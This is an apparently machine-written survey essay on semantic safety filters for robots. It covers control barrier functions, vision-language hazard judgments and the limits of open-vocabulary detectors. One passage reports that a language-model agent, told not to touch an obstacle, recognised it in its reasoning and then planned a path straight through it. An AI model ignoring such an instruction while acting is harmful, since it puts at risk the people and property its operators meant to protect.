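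Fourteen people rated the resulting robot motions in 16 set-ups. The planner got the best rating 134 times out of 224, compared with 62 for a human operating the robot and 14 and 13 for two learned robot policies. The planner got one of the top two ratings 196 times, and the human operator 191 times. This suggests that a planner using a language model's assessments of household danger, plus a little human data, moves a robot roughly the way people want.

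### How a barrier function holds the arm back

Most systems of this kind control the robot's motion with a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function $h(x)$ of the robot's state that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. The safety filter allows a command $u$ only if

$$\dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ would change under that command, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The robot may approach the edge of the safe region, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

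Suppose the space above the charger is off-limits, $h$ is the distance from the cup to the edge of that space, and $\alpha(h) = 2h$ per second. The cup can approach at up to 60 cm per second when it is 30 cm away, 20 cm per second at 10 cm, and zero at the edge. If the arm's controller commands 50 cm per second straight at the charger, the filter does nothing until the cup is 25 cm away, then slows it more as it gets closer. Motion parallel to the edge doesn't change $h$, so the filter doesn't limit it.

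The filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition. At each time step it solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{cmd}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $u_{\text{cmd}}$ is the original command. This is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. The filter doesn't need to know where the command came from, so the same filter works for a person with a joystick and for a neural network.

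A smaller $\alpha$ makes the robot more cautious. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Chen and Chandra (2026) use a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images, to adjust $\alpha$ while the robot drives. The VLM scores the camera image from 0 to 1 for how strongly the robot should yield to what is ahead. When Chen and Chandra replaced a harmless object with a person and kept the geometry the same, the robot left 0.405 m more clearance. Their VLM doesn't name or locate anything, so the method might help with an object that has no usable name. But the robot must already treat the object as an obstacle, and one caution score for the whole scene can't specify that the arm must not hold water above a charger.

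The guarantee that a CBF provides covers only the hazards written into $h$, so an object that the detector misses gets no barrier.

### From camera images to forbidden space

Brunke and colleagues build the barrier from camera images:

1. A camera that also measures depth takes 50 to 200 images of the scene from known positions.
2. A segmenter cuts each image into masks, and CLIP computes an embedding for each mask. The depth readings turn each mask into a point cloud, a set of points in 3D space.
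3. The software merges masks from different images when their positions and embeddings match. This gives a map with one point cloud and one embedding per object.
4. Each object gets the ScanNet200 category name that is closest to its embedding.
5. The language model judges each name against the object in the gripper and returns the unsafe pairs, such as (laptop, above).
6. For each unsafe pair, the software fits a smooth closed shape around the space that the gripper must stay out of.

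The fourth step is the obvious weak point, because the language model receives only an object's name, and ScanNet200 has no name for the charger. Proponents can reply fairly convincingly that the segmenter doesn't use the list of names, so it can cut out the charger anyway, and the charger's point cloud and embedding stay in the map. To add "hearing-aid charger", a designer would only have to encode that phrase and repeat the comparison in step 4, though the phrase might still fail to match the object.

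The shape in the last step is a superquadric, which can look like anything from an ellipsoid to a box with rounded corners. In coordinates centred on the shape, the formula is

$$g_i(x, y, z) = \left( \left|\frac{x}{a_i}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2} + \left|\frac{y}{b_i}\right|^{2/\epsilon_2} \right)^{\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1} + \left|\frac{z}{c_i}\right|^{2/\epsilon_1}$$

where $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ set the size and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set how boxy it is. The value is below 1 inside the shape, 1 on its surface and above 1 outside, so the barrier function is $h_i = g_i - 1$. For "above", the software copies the object's point cloud, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach and fits one shape around both, which gives a tall column over the object. The method has similar constructions for other relations, 12 in all, including "under" and "around".

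The filter then requires, for every unsafe pair,

$$\dot{h}_i(q, u) \geq -\alpha_i(h_i(q))$$

where $q$ is the arm's joint angles and $u$ is the joint velocities. In a demonstration of caution, Brunke and colleagues replaced $\alpha(h) = h^2$ with $\frac{1}{4}h^2$, so the arm could approach the boundary only a quarter as fast from the same point. The same program handles collisions and joint limits, and it penalises tilting when the gripper holds a cup of water. It ran 45 times per second.

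They first tested the filter with a person steering the arm, using 40 recorded trajectories for each method. In a scene with a laptop and books, a cup of water broke a rule in 59.4% of time steps with no filter, and in 41.9% with a filter that only prevented collisions. With the semantic filter, the figure was zero, as it was for every other combination of scene and object. But the test counted only violations of rules that the system itself had generated. If the map had labelled the laptop a tray, the language model might have returned no rule about it, and the score would still have been zero. The result is good evidence that the barrier works, but little evidence of how often the system builds the right one.

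The second set of tests took place in a real kitchen, with learned policies in place of the human operator. Brunke and colleagues trained diffusion policies, which generate motions by repeatedly refining random noise, for five transport tasks and ran five trials of each. Each task involved a hazard, such as fragile items, fire or electricity. The semantic filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. A collision filter would not stop either action, since the cup fits in the microwave and the stove can support the spray can. The kitchen results support the proponents' claim of generality better than the laptop example does, because one method covered several different kinds of danger.

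The filter didn't slow people down either. In a user study on moving a bottle, operators completed 132 transports per hour with it and 120 without, and the share of time spent breaking a rule fell from 5% to zero. Nothing in any of these scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so a charger that a person moves is a harder problem.

### A safety layer for learned robot policies

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands. A VLA has no explicit list of things to avoid. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety layer that works with an existing VLA without retraining.

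AEGIS prompts a VLM with the instruction and a camera image to get the colour and type of the single most critical obstacle, such as "Red milk carton". Grounding DINO searches the image for that phrase, and AEGIS keeps only the highest-scoring box. It uses depth readings from two cameras to turn the box into a point cloud. It then removes the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid covers the gripper. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and a quadratic program corrects the VLA's command whenever the gripper would approach too fast. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, less than 2% of the control cycle.

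To test it, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, an existing set of simulated manipulation tasks. They made two versions of each of 16 tasks, one with an obstacle close to the target object and one with an obstacle directly in the arm's path. Each of the 32 scenarios had 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. They used $\pi_{0.5}$ as the underlying VLA and tested it both with the gripper limited to moving without rotating and with its full range of motion.

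| Controller | Gripper motion | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | Translation only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | Translation only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ alone | Full | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | Full | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Avoiding collisions also helped the robot finish its tasks, partly because the unprotected VLA often knocked an obstacle over and then couldn't reach the target. The exception was long tasks with full motion, where completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues suspect that the safety layer sometimes pushes the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, where the VLA behaves erratically.

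Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle, provided that the system identifies the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoid fully encloses it. In the full-motion tests, 31% of episodes still ended with a collision. They attribute most of these collisions to perception errors: AEGIS picked the wrong obstacle, located it badly, or trimmed away too much of the point cloud. Some also happened because the barrier covers only the gripper, and another part of the arm hit something. Trimming can easily break the theorem's assumption that the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle. Removing the outermost 20% of points gets rid of stray depth readings, but it could also remove the neck of a wine bottle, leaving the neck outside the ellipsoid.

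Hu and colleagues' prompt also tells the VLM to choose the obstacle's name "preferably" from a predefined list, but a designer can lengthen the list by editing the prompt, and "preferably" lets the VLM choose a name outside it. The limit of one obstacle per scene seems more serious on a counter that holds a charger, a phone and a laptop. AEGIS prevents contact but not spills. Its ellipsoid would stop the gripper from hitting the charger, but a cup could still pass directly above the charger, so the rule about liquids would need a column like the one Brunke and colleagues use.

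SafeLIBERO provides little evidence about unusual objects. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists its obstacles as a moka pot, a storage box, a milk carton, a wine bottle, a mug and a book, most of which are among the easiest household objects to name. The remaining collisions therefore happened under conditions fairly favourable to a text query, though better engineering can evidently prevent many of them. Xu and colleagues reached 91.9% collision avoidance with full motion, over ten runs of each scenario. Their system uses GPT-6 Astra to write the robot's control program, SAM 3 to locate the obstacle, and separate software to check each planned route against the obstacle's box before the arm moves.

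Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra without the route check, leaving its other robot skills in place and telling it not to touch the obstacle. It avoided collisions in only 34.4% of episodes. They report that the agent correctly identified the obstacle in its reasoning, then planned a path straight through it. This supports the proponents' preference for a barrier over an instruction. Recognising the charger protects it only if its position reaches a part of the system that can reject a motion.

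### Choosing the query after seeing the room

Ravichandran and colleagues come closest to a robot that needs no list of hazards. Their system, CORE, gives a VLM the robot's current camera image and general guidance about safety, but no names of particular hazards. The VLM outputs short expressions such as AROUND(wet_floor_sign) or ON(floor) and labels each one as a safe or unsafe area. SAM 3 then finds the named things in the image. AROUND adds a margin to the object's mask, and BETWEEN fills the gap between several objects, so a row of traffic cones can mark off an area.

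The software removes the unsafe pixels from the safe ones and uses depth to project the result onto a floor map with 20 cm cells. Each cell gets an estimated probability of being safe,

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts are the safe and unsafe points observed in that cell so far. Cells at 0.5 or above form the safe region, and the barrier function is the distance to its edge. Averaging over many observations means that one bad frame need not open or close a path, though it doesn't help when the detector makes the same mistake in every frame.

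In simulation, Ravichandran and colleagues ran 30 trials in which the robot's planned route was unsafe. CORE prevented the violation in 28, and a version given the correct rules in advance prevented it in 29. A third version, whose rules were written by a language model before deployment without seeing the scene, prevented it in only 5. That model had to use generic terms such as "hazard_indicator", which worked only for obvious things like prominent warning signs. This comparison is probably the best evidence for text queries in robot safety, because all three versions used the same controller and nearly all of the difference came from whether the robot had the right terms for the scene.

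They then ran 30 trials on Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. Half of the trials had an unsafe planned route and half had a safe one. CORE succeeded in 13 of the 15 trials of each kind, or 86.6% overall. A filter that only avoided obstacles completed every safe route but prevented none of the unsafe ones, so it succeeded in 50%. In one of CORE's four failures, the VLM was too cautious and blocked a safe path. The other three came from misdetected objects or badly placed boundaries. As with AEGIS, failures came mainly from perception and never from the barrier itself.

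Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate a guarantee that at least 90% of the robot's journeys will be safe. Because a hazard that is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next, they set aside a third of the permitted risk, about 3% of journeys, for situations where the VLM can't see the hazard at all, and they assume cautious detection rates for the rest. This is a sensible way to handle repeated misses, but they took the detection rates from the VLM's results on 100 test images. Those results measure whether the VLM named the right hazards, not whether SAM 3 then found them, which was the most common failure on the real robot.

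The VLM took 4.4 seconds on average to produce its rules, and the barrier only works if the robot identifies an unsafe area before entering it. A walking robot can usually see traffic cones from several metres away. On a kitchen counter, the charger may be 30 cm from the cup, and a cup moving at half a metre per second would travel more than 2 metres before the VLM finished. So a kitchen robot would have to inspect the counter before picking up the cup, as Brunke and colleagues' robot does when it builds its map.

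The query can also come from the owner. Feng and colleagues built a filter for robots that drive around a home or office and follow spoken-style instructions such as "don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o converts each instruction into a form listing the type of rule, the object, the distance to keep and any speed limit. In 60 attempts, it filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other 8. The filter doesn't use a CBF. It simulates many possible motions a short way ahead and picks a safe one close to the original command. This makes it easier to add new kinds of rule while the robot runs, but loses the formal guarantee.

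Feng and colleagues find the object by combining two segmenters. CLIPSeg accepts any text but draws blurry outlines. The other model draws accurate outlines, and the software keeps those of its regions that overlap enough with CLIPSeg's. In simulation, with perfect depth readings, the robot obeyed its instructions in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of instruction. It both obeyed and reached its destination within the 35-second limit in 92% of runs for rules about not passing beneath things, but in only 60% for vague rules such as "be extra careful near stairs".

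Much of the benefit came from accurate outlines. Feng and colleagues compared their method with one that locates objects with OWLv2. When the robot had to avoid an area, oversized forbidden regions stopped the OWLv2 version from reaching its goal in time in 45% of runs, compared with 5% for theirs. In a test with a real robot and a standing desk, the OWLv2 version got stuck for the same reason, the version with a purely geometric filter tried to drive under the desk, and Feng and colleagues' version went around it. Relying on outlines carries its own risk for small objects, however. If the second segmenter merges the charger with the counter, the system may have no separate charger region to keep, even when CLIPSeg has responded to the word. Feng and colleagues list missed detections among their system's failure modes.

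### Adding a name to a list

Several of these systems still contain a list, so critics can fairly question how open their vocabularies are. The list is perhaps most visible in Chen and colleagues' system, which compares each part of the camera image with stored examples of the 338 categories, five per category, and takes the nearest match. It then looks up how dangerous that category is for the object in the gripper. As in other best-name systems, every part gets a category, even when the fit is poor.

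They reply that people can add object categories and safety rules at any time through the language model. To add "hearing-aid charger", someone would collect a few pictures, compute their features and ask the language model to rate the new category against the 338 existing ones. They chose a lookup table partly because it is easy to read and extend. The other systems need even less work: the new entry is one more phrase to compare with the map in Brunke and colleagues' filter, and a few words in a prompt in AEGIS. In CORE, the VLM can use the phrase without anyone adding it.

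This reply is convincing about how easily the list can be extended. Having to type new names is much less of a constraint than having to retrain the detector, and a manufacturer could send a longer list to every robot overnight. The reply is less convincing about whether a longer list improves protection, because none of these experiments adds a name for an object that the system previously failed to protect and then counts how often the robot protects it. Chen and colleagues come closest, because their robot trials included a few objects, such as a drone, that were in neither the human videos nor the language model's list. The lookup matched the drone to the category it most resembled, which works well only when the two also involve similar dangers. Someone, or a VLM viewing the counter, also still has to supply the missing name.

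## The case that a detector still finds only what it is asked for

Text queries make it easy to add a name, but critics point out that someone still has to think of it. An open-vocabulary detector reports only names on its query list, so if nobody has listed the hearing-aid charger, the detector either ignores it or labels it as something else. On this view, text queries only move the fixed list of classes from the training data to the prompt, where it is much easier to edit but can be just as incomplete.

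People who rely on these detectors accept that the detectors need a list of objects to look for. *ROVI* (2025), which describes an image dataset labelled with the help of such detectors, notes that users still have to specify a limited set of possible objects somehow. The disagreement is over how often detectors give unlisted objects the wrong names, and whether software can write a nearly complete list.

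### Searching only for absent objects

*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) measures open-set errors, in which a detector gives an object a name from its query list although the object's own name is not on the list. Researchers traditionally called an object "open-set" if its class was missing from a model's training data. The paper instead calls an object open-set if its name is missing from the query list, even if the model was trained on many photos of it. If a robot searches only for mugs and sponges, a laptop is an open-set object, and labeling it a mug is an open-set error.

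The study ran each detector twice on each of 4,952 COCO images, which contain 36,781 labelled objects in 80 classes. The first run used all 80 class names, and the study recorded the correct detections. The second used only the names of classes absent from that image. For example, a photo of a cup, a bowl and an oven would get the other 77 names, including "laptop" and "surfboard". Every detection in the second run was therefore an open-set error, assuming the labels were complete. The study set no minimum score, then tested whether any threshold could separate the correct detections from the errors.

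The table shows the results. Where they tried several ways of scoring confidence, it gives the best figure.

| Detector | Open-set errors with no threshold | Precision when keeping 95% of correct detections | Correct detections kept at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLDet | 112,923 | 21.9% | 48.5% |
| OVR-CNN | 190,146 | 15.3% | 43.6% |
| RegionCLIP | 493,940 | 9.9% | 40.9% |
| Detic | 495,200 | 8.1% | 42.2% |
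| CORA | 495,200 | 8.1% | 24.7% |
| ViLD | 1,485,600 | 8.4% | 16.3% |
| OV-DETR | 1,485,600 | 5.9% | 47.3% |

The error counts look worse than they are. The largest, 1,485,600, is exactly 300 per image, and another, 495,200, is exactly 100 per image, so the software probably returned its maximum number of boxes for every image. If all those boxes had scores near zero, a threshold would remove them before the robot could act on them.

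The last two columns show that a threshold doesn't solve the problem. VLDet did best on both measures. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of its correct detections also let through about 50,000 errors, or ten per image. A threshold high enough for 95% precision reduced the errors to about 380 in the whole dataset, but left only about 7,150 correct detections, equal to a fifth of the labelled objects. A monitor with the first setting would steer the cup around many harmless objects, and one with the second would probably let it pass over many laptops.

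Four of the seven detectors (OV-DETR, Detic, VLDet and CORA) score each name independently. They include both the best and the worst performer in the third column, so independent scoring didn't reliably prevent wrong names. High benchmark accuracy didn't either, since ViLD had the highest AP50 of the seven (46.4) but was the worst overall at separating correct detections from open-set errors.

The test is in some ways harder than detecting objects in a kitchen. Most images came with more than 70 absent names, each a chance for error, whereas a robot might search for ten names in total. Miller and colleagues also count all wrong names equally, including those that wouldn't change how a robot treats the object. The figures therefore probably overstate how often a wrong name would lead to a wrong action, though nobody can tell by how much without knowing which names the detectors confused.

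### Adding a "none of these" option

Miller and colleagues tried to reduce the errors with negative embeddings, which are extra vectors on the query list. Like OVSeg's "no object" entry, these let the software reject any box that matches one of them better than it matches a real name. Most of the detectors already had one, usually a vector of zeros, and Miller and colleagues added more by encoding nonsense words such as "braxl" or by drawing random vectors with the same average and spread as the vectors for the real names.

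The results for Detic show the trade-off:

| Added to Detic's query list | Open-set errors | Correct detections | AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 495,200 | 14,670 | 39.1 |
| 100 nonsense words | 265,373 | 14,287 | 38.8 |
| 5 random vectors | 6,346 | 10,070 | 30.6 |
| 100 random vectors | 0 | 371 | 0.7 |

Five random vectors removed nearly 99% of the errors, but also 31% of the correct detections. With 100 random vectors, Detic made no errors because it detected almost nothing. The nonsense words had a much smaller effect and left about half of the errors in place.

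Other detectors behaved differently. For OV-DETR, 100 random vectors removed three quarters of the errors and lowered AP50 only from 43.0 to 42.6. For CORA, they removed 26 errors out of 495,200. Miller and colleagues found no clear design feature that explained the difference, so a designer would have to test the method on each detector. Even where the method works well, it only stops the robot from treating the charger as a coaster and doesn't add the charger to its safety vocabulary.

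### Why not list everything?

Listing every noun in the dictionary may not solve the problem of unlisted objects. Miller and colleagues tested a version of this approach on image classifiers, which assign one name from a list to a whole picture. They started with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and added related names from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. As the list grew, the classifiers named fewer pictures correctly and got worse at rejecting pictures of unlisted things, because each added name could be wrongly assigned to a picture.

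Miller and colleagues didn't repeat this test on detectors, and the effect should depend on whether the class names influence one another, as they do in Grounding DINO but not in OWL-ViT. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in a small trial on images of simulated homes. Grounding DINO's highest score fell from 0.30 in a search for one class to 0.12 in a search for eight at once. A monitor with a threshold of 0.2 would have reported a detection only in the one-class search.

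Pätzold, Nogga and Behnke (2025) provide better evidence in *Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Open-Vocabulary Instance Segmentation and Tracking*. They photographed 12 cluttered household scenes and wrote a unique description of each visible object, about 20 per picture. They then ran several detectors on each picture with a short list of only that picture's descriptions and a long list of the descriptions for all 12. A retrained version of Grounding DINO found 53% of the objects with the short list and 12% with the long one, even though the researchers picked the most favourable threshold for each list. OWLv2's recall fell only from 22% to 16%, which fits its independent scoring, but it was poor with either list.

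The same comparison on COCO gave a much smaller drop for the Grounding DINO version, from 68% with only the classes in the picture to 64% with all 80. COCO's names are short and mostly distinct, while a list of some 240 household descriptions will contain many that resemble each other. So similarity between entries may matter more than their number. That could be a problem for a safety vocabulary, because an owner who wants to protect particular things would naturally add similar entries, such as "hearing-aid charger", "phone charger" and "toothbrush charger".

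The effect can be extreme on images unlike the training data. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026), Grounding DINO found 218 of 86,558 objects when given a list of all 80 classes. Kitchens resemble the training data far more than aerial photos do, so a home robot's detector should miss far fewer objects.

### What newer detectors change

The seven detectors that Miller and colleagues tested date from 2021 to 2023. They did not include OWLv2, Grounding DINO or SAM 3, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the full test on these models.

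The closest evidence is a small trial in *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), which used OWL-ViT to search 100 COCO images only for classes absent from them. At a threshold of 0.10, OWL-ViT returned at least one box for about 6% of the 2,799 pairs of an image and an absent class, or somewhat under two wrong names per image. That is far fewer than ten errors per image, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the trial counted names instead of boxes and didn't report how many objects OWL-ViT found at that threshold.

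SAM 3 would probably do even better, because it was trained on hard negatives and has a presence score. The older error rates are therefore weak evidence about a robot built today.

The first half of the critics' argument doesn't depend on those error rates, though. Even a detector that never mislabeled an object would miss a charger that wasn't on its list, and the robot could protect the charger from a spill only if someone changed the list.

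### Letting a model write the list

Proponents can reasonably answer that a VLM can generate a list of objects for each scene from an image of the counter, much as AEGIS uses one to name the main obstacle. The list would be short, which suits detectors like Grounding DINO, and nobody would need to think of the charger in advance. This approach depends on how complete the lists are.

Pätzold and colleagues built this kind of system and used it on a home robot that won its league at the RoboCup@Home 2024 competition. There, the system found cooking ingredients in a mock apartment. A VLM writes a name and a description of up to ten words for each object it sees. The detector searches for the descriptions, and the VLM then checks a crop of each detection. On the 12 household scenes, GPT-4o listed about 14 objects per picture, while people had labelled about 20. After detection and checking, the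 system found 46% of the labelled objects. Pätzold and colleagues note that it tends to cover the large objects in the foreground. These rarely include small items such as a hearing-aid charger.

Pandey and colleagues found bigger gaps with a smaller VLM, which had about 7 billion parameters and might plausibly run on board a robot. They had it list the objects in 8,135 frames from simulated homes. With the original prompt and low-resolution images, it named 24.1% of the visible object types. Part of the shortfall came from the prompt, which in some rooms limited the list to doors and other ways out. With sharper images and a better prompt, the model named 50.1%.

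The better prompt contained a list of 106 object types and an instruction to leave out anything that matched none of them. In a trial on 300 frames, this prompt accounted for more of the gain than the sharper images did. The list was reasonable because the researchers' questions covered a fixed set of objects, but it limited the system to predefined classes again. If chargers had not been on the list, the system would have left them out by design.

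In a later step, Pandey and colleagues tried to reduce false reports with rules that deleted 25 object types, including "Laptop" and "Knife", from the robot's memory. Although this raised precision from 47.5% to 65.7% and barely changed overall recall, a safety monitor that used the same memory would never protect a laptop. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the types that remained, the system named toilets in 96% of the frames where they were visible and drawers and shelves in 2%.

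Results are better with stronger components. *VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) tested SAM 3 on LVIS. The detector's average precision was 59.1 with the official class list and 49.9 when Qwen3-VL, a VLM with 8 billion parameters, wrote the list from the image. For rare classes it fell by about the same amount, from 61.9 to 52.6, so the VLM's omissions weren't concentrated on unusual objects. This is probably the best measurement of how much precision a current detector loses with a machine-written list, and the loss is moderate. It should also shrink as VLMs improve. With another detector, replacing an older VLM with Qwen3-VL raised the score from 41.7 to 44.8.

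A robot that maps its surroundings can look at each object more than once. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) describes a robot whose map of a laboratory included 35 of the 44 objects on a human inventory. Most of the missing objects were small or thin. In an office, the more common problem was vague naming, such as "dark chair" for a leather armchair. Vagueness could matter a lot for the charger. If a VLM lists it as a "white plastic box," the detector can find it, but the name doesn't identify it as electronic.

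The largest models can be very thorough when they know what to list. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models list every shape in 50 crowded synthetic scenes, one of which contained 173 shapes. GPT-6.1 produced a perfect list for 20 scenes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 39. The scenes had only five kinds of shape, so this tests thoroughness more than knowledge of household objects.

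Shi and colleagues also found that a model tends to repeat its mistakes about particular objects, so running it again is a weak check. In a task of clicking the right item on a screen, comparing GPT-6.1's answer with a second answer from the same model exposed 17% of its misses, while comparing it with a cheaper model's answer exposed 61% but also raised more false alarms. A robot could likewise combine lists from two different VLMs, though the combined list would be longer and contain more near-duplicates, which hurt the Grounding DINO version in Pätzold and colleagues' test.

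For a safety monitor, having the dangerous objects on the list matters more than the length of the list. *HomeSafeBench* (2025) tests something closer to this by having VLMs explore simulated homes and report common hazards. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 34.7%, compared with 98.0% for a human inspector. All the models missed hazards much more often than they reported ones that weren't there. They also had to navigate the homes themselves, so some of the misses may be hazards that never came into view. If a VLM supplies a detector's list, the detector can't make up for the other misses, because it never receives the names of those hazards.

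VLM-written lists seem to improve on lists that a designer writes in advance, and the critics' claim that the list has merely moved understates the improvement. But the completeness figures come from different models and settings, and range from about a quarter of object types to about four fifths of objects. None of them measures how often a current VLM would list a hearing-aid charger on a crowded counter.

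### Hazards that are not objects

Even a complete list of objects can leave out the danger. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot recognises the lamp and the pitcher, and its monitor keeps the arm well away from the pitcher. When the robot lifts the lamp, the cord tightens and pulls the pitcher over the edge. The monitor reports no violation because the arm never touched the pitcher.

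The monitor has an atomic proposition for "the arm is touching the pitcher" but none for "moving the lamp would move the pitcher". Adding "lamp cord" to the query list helps only a little. The detector might outline the cord and show that it crosses the handle in the image, but a cord hanging in front of a handle can look almost the same as one looped through it.

A scene also has many more possible relations than objects. A table with 20 objects has 190 pairs, and each pair could be touching, tied together, stacked or leaning. The spatial relations in Brunke and colleagues' filter describe places where the held object shouldn't go, not how one object might drag another.

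Past events can create hazards that no image shows. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, gets interrupted while rinsing it, and later has to wipe a light-coloured chair. A detector can find the folded cloth, but the cloth's appearance doesn't show whether it still has paint on it.

Both examples are thought experiments, so they show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. Proponents can also reply that a VLM can name relations as well as objects. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a VLM first decides whether to refuse a task. If it accepts the task, it names pairs of objects that could be hazardous together and the spatial relations to avoid, and the software turns these into regions that the arm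 steers around. This works for relations that the robot might create, such as holding a cup above a laptop. The cord is harder because the relation exists before the robot acts, so the VLM has to identify it in the image.

The one direct measurement here is discouraging, though it comes from a small model. Pandey and colleagues' VLM was also supposed to report relations such as "touching" and "behind". It recovered 1.1% of the true relations with the original set-up and 4.4% after all the repairs. Missed objects explain part of this, since the system has to find both objects to report a relation between them. But if the repaired system found each object about half the time, independently, it would find both objects in about a quarter of the relations. So it probably failed to report most relations even between objects it had found.

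Tsai and colleagues propose a simple test with two versions of a scene. The request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same, but the cord changes so that moving the lamp pulls the pitcher in only one version. If the robot can't see which version it faces, they say, it should look from another angle or ask the user. A detector with "lamp" and "pitcher" on its list would return nearly the same boxes in both versions. A monitor that works only from those boxes would therefore make the same decision in both, either blocking a safe movement or letting the pitcher fall.

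## The case for finding objects first and naming them second

A robot can avoid knocking the hearing-aid charger off the counter without having a name for it, as long as it detects that something is there. Supporters of a third view therefore want robots to find every object without naming it, keep clear of all of them by default, and use names only for rules that depend on them. The most basic rule, not hitting things, would then need no query list, so it would apply to the charger even if nobody had listed it. An unlisted charger would lose only the protection of rules that depend on its name.

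### Keeping clear of whatever is there

Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators*, build a safety filter that uses no names at all. They start from an occupancy map, which divides the space around the robot into cells and marks each one as free or occupied. They then compute a single barrier function $h$ for the whole scene by solving Poisson's equation,

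$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f$$

in the free space, with $h = 0$ on every surface. The designer chooses $f$, which must be negative, and this makes $h$ positive everywhere in the free space. In one dimension, with $f = -2$ and two objects 40 cm apart, the solution is $h = x(0.4 - x)$, where $x$ is the distance in metres from one of the objects. It is zero at each object and highest halfway between them.

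The function follows the shape of whatever is on the counter, so the filter doesn't need to fit an ellipsoid around each object, the way AEGIS does around its one named obstacle. The filter also covers the whole arm. Wilkinson and colleagues pick points on the arm's surface so that every other surface point lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one of them, and then shrink the free space by $\varepsilon$. They prove that if the chosen points stay inside the shrunken space, no part of the arm can hit anything. A larger $\varepsilon$ means fewer points to check but a wider buffer, and the largest values sometimes left the filter with no safe command in a tight workspace. They ran the method on a real seven-joint arm among moving obstacles.

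The guarantee depends on the map's accuracy. A coarse grid could miss a charger 2 cm tall, and the filter would then treat the space the charger occupies as free.

A filter of this kind also gives a person and a chair of the same size the same margin, so Yang, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAGE*, call such methods "semantically blind". Their system, for a four-legged robot, finds objects first and names them afterwards. It combines distance measurements from several sensors into an occupancy grid and groups neighbouring occupied cells into clusters. A camera network separately detects people, and a tracker attaches the label to the matching cluster and keeps it there for a while after the person leaves the camera's view. The filter gives labelled clusters a wider margin, using settings the researchers tuned by hand.

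If the robot fails to identify someone as a person, it still gives them the margin it would give a chair. This is a much milder failure than giving them no margin, as a system that builds barriers only around named things would.

### Finding whatever does not belong

An occupancy grid can merge objects that touch, and the robot needs to separate them before it can name them. Allgeuer and colleagues do this with ordinary camera images in AnomNOVIC, a system for a humanoid torso that works at a table:

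1. The robot turns its head through a grid of positions and photographs its empty table, with the lighting, background and arm positions varied. This gave 7,500 images, which nobody had to label.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, learns to rebuild the empty table. During training, software pastes 2 to 25 cut-out objects onto each picture. The network learns to leave them out of the rebuilt image and to mark their pixels on a separate mask.
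3. When a real object is on the table, the network rebuilds the scene without it. The software draws boxes around regions that differ from the rebuilt image or that the mask marks as foreign.
4. A classifier called NOVIC takes a crop around each box and produces a noun. It needs no list of candidates, and its training covered about 43,000 object nouns.

Allgeuer and colleagues tested the system on 585 images of a tabletop with changing arrangements of 28 objects. The results table gives AP50, as a range where they tested several versions.

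| System | Task | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| AnomNOVIC | Find objects, ignoring names | 88.2% |
| AnomNOVIC | Find and name, with a list of candidate names | 61–67% |
| AnomNOVIC | Find and name, with no list | 43–50% |
| YOLO-World-v2, the best prompted baseline | Find and name, with a list | 27.8% |
| YOLOE, the only prompt-free baseline | Find and name, with no list | 21–24% |

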